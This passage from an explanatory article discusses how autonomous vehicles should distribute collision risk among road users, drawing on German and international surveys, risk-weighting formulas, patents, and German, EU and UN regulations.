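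This makes it unlikely that the German result was peculiar to Germany, but how much agreement it shows is less clear. People who give severity very different weights could all leave the middle, as the calculation above illustrates, and some people miss the middle even when they aim for it. In the German follow-up, the average answer was almost exactly central, but individual answers were typically about 12 steps from the middle. Small national differences would also be hard to detect. If each country's estimate were as precise as the German one for the empty car, a standard test would detect a difference between two countries' slopes only if it were at least about 1.7 steps per unit, which is large compared with the German slope of 2.17.

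Krügel and Uhl infer that a global consensus is easier to reach on the risk ethics of driving than on the ethics of crashing. One difference among the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries was that respondents in the Western cluster were much more likely to strongly prefer saving the many over the few, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. By contrast, the eight-country study found hardly any national difference on a closely related question, which supports the inference.

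However, the clusters also differed over age. The German slider task left out age, sex, social status and obedience to the law, so part of the new agreement may come from asking a less divisive question. Role can also divide countries. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in the United Kingdom and Japan, found that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for prioritising pedestrians than UK respondents. Its explanations include communitarian values, recent publicity about accidents involving elderly drivers, and lower car ownership.

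### Do cyclists get extra room?

The German survey also tested for a risk bonus, meaning extra safety distance for a type of road user beyond what the number of possible victims explains. When the empty AV drove between a car with one person on the left and a cyclist on the right, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). As the number of people in the car on the left rose from one to five, participants moved the AV about 7 steps towards the cyclist. When a car with one person replaced the cyclist, they moved the AV about 13 steps towards that car, but the difference between the two trends was not significant either.

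In the preprint, Krügel and Uhl wrote that cyclists received a small bonus overall, and reported significant differences when four or five people sat in the car on the left. In the 2024 article, they wrote only that the results "may indicate" a bonus. Cyclists' greater vulnerability could not justify it, since every collision was fatal for everyone. They suggested that the reason was instead that cyclists impose less risk on others than drivers do.

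The eight-country study, which had about six times as many participants as the German one, found that people in no country favored cyclists more than their higher vulnerability explains. The German effect was therefore probably due to chance or too small to matter. Cyclists may still deserve more room on a real road, because a collision that barely dents a car can kill a cyclist.

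## What the findings mean for driving software and regulation as of 2026

Krügel and Uhl propose that developers train a driving algorithm on value judgments like these from a representative sample, perhaps collected in a popular vote. The idea rests on contract theories of risk, which allow exposing people to a risk only if they have agreed that it is acceptable. It is impossible to get consent from everyone around a car before each manoeuvre, but they suggest that software trained this way could count as an "aggregate consensus".

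Survey participants also answer before any concrete situation arises. At the wheel, the same people would follow their immediate interests, regardless of the distance they think drivers should keep. An AV can drive according to the principle they endorsed on reflection. Krügel and Uhl count this as an ethical benefit of AVs, in addition to fewer accidents.

A government or manufacturer might still prefer to set its own principle. Krügel and Uhl would then want to know whether it matches people's preferences or whether somebody is imposing it "for commercial or paternalistic reasons". Manufacturers could hardly meet this demand without publishing the principles they follow, although the article does not explicitly require them to publish.

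Developers could not train a car on the German data as they stand, because a step on the slider does not correspond to a distance on a road. A survey meant for training would also have to give the collision probabilities as numbers.

Binding drivers in advance also takes a choice away from them. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) describe two views in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*. Gogoll and Müller argue that one mandatory ethics setting would serve society best. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose an "ethical knob" that owners could turn from altruist to egoist, with a higher insurance premium for those who favour themselves. Krügel and Uhl's proposal needs something like the mandatory setting, because owners could use the knob to go back on the principle.

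### Preferences, prejudice and consent

Hölzer (2025), a doctoral candidate who also works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, reviewed Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) in *Enter Technico*. Hölzer agrees with the book that public opinion should inform regulation, but warns against inferring what a car ought to do from what people prefer, because a survey can't show whether people's judgments are right.

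Paulo and Kirchmair share the worry. They use a method called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, in which a policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits established moral theories. Where the result is unclear, they use human rights to decide. On age, for example, surveys conflict, Kantian ethics forbids any distinction and utilitarianism favours the young, so they rely on the right to equality and conclude that the car should ignore age. Hölzer objects that the method largely leaves open how to weigh preferences against theories, and that human rights may rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose. This would be a serious gap for a car's position in its lane, because human rights law does not prescribe distances.

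Krügel and Uhl could reply that their argument depends on people consenting to a rule, not on the rule being correct. People can agree to a speed limit without proving that it is the right one. But they have to know what they are agreeing to, and the German participants answered a short online survey; they did not vote on a rule for real cars.

Public preferences may also be prejudiced. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) discuss evidence that some of the Moral Machine's results arose because visitors had to choose one victim or the other. According to Hölzer, when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, the share who would save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Paulo and colleagues still conclude that research on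 moral preferences has an important role in regulation.

Researchers disagree about whether people still prefer to save more lives when they can choose equality instead. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 60% chose to save more lives and 40% chose equality. The equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, which may have made it look harmless, so the second study reworded it. Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6% then preferred to save more lives and 17.9% preferred equality. Hölzer reads the supplementary data as showing 81.6% for equality, which would remove a central piece of the book's evidence.

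Paulo and colleagues' chapter supports both readings. The new wording reduced support for equality on age from 77% to 61%, so a rise from 40% to 82% on the number of lives would be odd. But in the chapter, obedience to the law is the only exception to a general preference for equality, which fits Hölzer's reading of the second study.

The slider task is less exposed to this problem. Its middle position gave both neighbours the same risk, so anyone who wanted equal treatment could choose it. The task also left out age, sex and status, so participants had little basis for prejudiced choices. The control questions screened out uninformed answers, which a popular vote could not do.

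Even a well-informed majority cannot consent on behalf of each person exposed. Take again the empty AV between five people and one, in the position with the fewest expected deaths. The single person's risk there is 2.24 times as high as in the middle, and the risk to each of the five is 0.45 times as high. Someone who is the single person in a share f of such encounters, and one of the five in the rest, gains from the rule only if:

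2.24 × f + 0.45 × (1 − f) < 1

This requires f to be below about 31%. People who usually travel in full cars would gain, but someone who commutes alone would bear more risk than if AVs stayed in the middle. A sample's average answer does not show that that commuter agreed.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would not work either, because any one person could veto traffic that everyone else relies on. Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Krügel and Uhl draw on, proposes a different test in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Under this test, the lone commuter could object to the lane rule by itself, but perhaps not to AVs as a whole, if they prevent enough accidents to leave the commuter safer than before. Somebody would have to calculate how the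 rule affects different groups over time, because a survey of preferences cannot show this.

### How risk enters the software

Companies have considered numerical trade-offs between risks for more than a decade. In three US patents from 2014, 2015 and 2019, Google and later Waymo, which took over its self-driving car work, describe how a car could compare possible actions. For each bad event an action might cause, the software multiplies the size of the harm by its probability to get a penalty, then adds up the penalties for that action. To use invented numbers, a harm of 1,000 with a probability of 0.1% gives a penalty of 1, and a harm of 10 with a probability of 20% gives a penalty of 2, so the car would accept the rarer but graver risk. Krügel and Uhl point out that the patents don't specify who should set the size of a harm, or how.

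Another Google patent from 2014 describes adjusting a car's position within its lane. The car could protect itself by moving away from a truck and towards a small car, or it could keep extra distance from vulnerable road users. The same mechanism can therefore serve opposite priorities. A patent shows only which ideas a company wanted legal rights to, so these four patents do not show how Waymo's cars distribute risk on the road.

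Geisslinger and colleagues published a more explicit scheme. For each path u that the car could take, they define the risk to a road user as:

R(u) = p(u) × H(u)

Here p is the collision probability and H the estimated harm, where 1 stands for death. The software combines the risks and harms of all road users into one cost and prefers the path where it is lowest:

J = (wB × JB + wE × JE + wM × JM) × γ^t

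- JB, the Bayesian cost, is the sum of everyone's risks.
- JE, the equality cost, is the sum of the differences in risk between all pairs of road users.
- JM, the maximin cost, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability.
- wB, wE and wM are the weights of the three principles.
- γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes a risk count for less the more time steps t it lies ahead.

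Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles because each fails on its own. The Bayesian cost doesn't reflect who bears the risk. Under the equality principle alone, a car would choose two certain deaths over a 1% chance of a trivial injury to one person, because the two people who die bear equal risk. Under the maximin principle alone, it would inflict a harm of 0.99 on any number of people to avoid a 1% chance that one person dies.

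In the German survey's case of five people against one, the formula's result depends heavily on the weights. Every collision there is fatal, so the maximin cost is the same at every position. The Bayesian cost favours moving towards the single person, while the equality cost favours the middle. The table, which is not from Geisslinger and colleagues, uses the same exponential assumption as the earlier calculation and counts each occupant separately.

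| Weight of equality, relative to the Bayesian weight | Shift, relative to the shift with the fewest expected deaths | Single person's risk, relative to the middle | Risk to each of the five, relative to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 or more | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A fairly small weight on equality is enough to keep the car in the middle. So the modest average shift in Germany could reflect concern about treating the single person fairly, not only a weak interest in the number of people at risk.

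Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, comes close to what Krügel and Uhl propose. Geisslinger weights ethical principles according to participants' preferences in a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, then tests the resulting algorithm in 2,000 simulated scenarios. This software is easier to explain than software trained directly on preferred positions, because an investigator can see which principle dominated a decision. But the public can weigh only the principles the designer has included.

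In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues asked whose risk the software should reduce. They simulated 683 scenarios of turning at junctions, merging and motorway driving, in which the AV minimised its own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Risk here means the expected severity of a collision, which can differ between the two parties.

Compared with the self-interested AV, the one that used the average raised its own risk score by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.28%. Considering only other people's risk worked worst, because it put the AV in much more danger without consistently making the others much safer than the average did. In one T-junction scenario, the self-interested AV turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two versions stopped to let that vehicle pass.

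However, the scores are the software's estimates, not actual injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the AV, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict its movements. They also chose to give both perspectives equal weight, rather than basing the weights on a survey.

### Can a car know who is in the next one?

The main finding of the slider surveys, that people care how many could die, is hard to put into practice. Geisslinger and colleagues state that an AV lacks data on how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit and whether they wear seat belts. It can estimate the type of road user, its mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact, and use these to estimate the energy of a collision. Such software would not distinguish a car with five people from an identical car with one, so it would drive midway between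 them.

Krügel and Uhl expect that connected vehicles could exchange passenger counts. But a driver whose car falsely reported five passengers would gain room at other people's expense, the data would reveal who travels with company and when, and older cars and cyclists would send nothing. Without these messages, an AV could still use rough vehicle categories, since a bus usually carries more people than a car. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always count the people involved in a situation, partly because pedestrians can be hidden from the sensors.

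### What the rules cover

A rule can limit the total risk that AVs cause, govern how they distribute it, or apply only when a crash is unavoidable. Krügel and Uhl's surveys concern the distribution of risk in ordinary traffic, on which binding rules offer the least guidance.

The German ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. Rule 2 allows approval only if AVs cause less harm overall than human drivers, which concerns total risk. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing people by personal features such as age or gender and offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reasoned that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so such programming is in everyone's interest if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Moving towards the emptier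 car does not lower everyone's risk equally in a single encounter, and probably does not in the long run either for people who commute alone.

Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life first and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) think it plausible that the Act follows the commission in rejecting the offsetting of lives, but they call for a clear statement on whether the number of people may count. The rule on personal characteristics does not clearly settle this, because the number of people in a car is not obviously a personal characteristic of any of them.

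In 2016, according to Geisslinger and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz announced that its self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety before that of pedestrians. Under a rule introduced by a German decree in 2022, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important. But this rule applies to unavoidable danger, not to the choice of a position in the lane.

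The expert report that the European Commission published in 2020 comes closest to addressing Krügel and Uhl's question. Two of its recommendations concern the distribution of risk, though neither is binding. Recommendation 5 is that AVs adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users. The eight-country study is compatible with this, since it found no preference for cyclists beyond what their vulnerability explains. Recommendation 6 links behaviour in dilemmas to the way a car continuously distributes risk in pursuit of safety and equality.

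Binding international rules mostly limit total risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on more highly automated vehicles, define only "unreasonable" risk, not "risk" itself. Both define it as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. A car could meet this standard while shifting risk from its passengers to cyclists, as long as the total fell.

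Regulation No. 157 is stricter about swerving. According to Hölzer's summary, a car may swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for occupants and others, does not cause a collision with another road user, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer concludes, as Davnall did, that braking should be the default, but this applies only to imminent crashes.

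The draft behind the global UN rules of June 2026 kept the careful human driver as its benchmark and required manufacturers to document why their system is free of unreasonable risk. That benchmark also limits total risk but does not itself determine how a car should distribute that risk.

| Rule | Total risk | Distribution in ordinary traffic | Unavoidable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 (advisory) | Less harm than human drivers | No formula | No personal features, no offsetting of victims |
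| German Act of 2021 and decree of 2022 | Avoid and reduce harm | No formula | Life first, no personal characteristics, no priority for occupants |
| European expert report, 2020 (advisory) | Improve safety | Adapt to vulnerable road users, pursue equality | Follow from the general distribution of risk |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No worse than a careful human driver | No formula | Strict conditions for swerving |
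| UN rules of 2026 | Careful human driver as benchmark | Not determined by the benchmark | Not determined by the benchmark |

German law also complicates distributing risk openly. Nolte and colleagues found that some passages of the 2022 decree compare an AV's risk with the general risk of local traffic, while others require that the AV not endanger life and limb at all. Read literally, the stricter passages would prohibit an AV from driving anywhere between two other road users, even in the middle.
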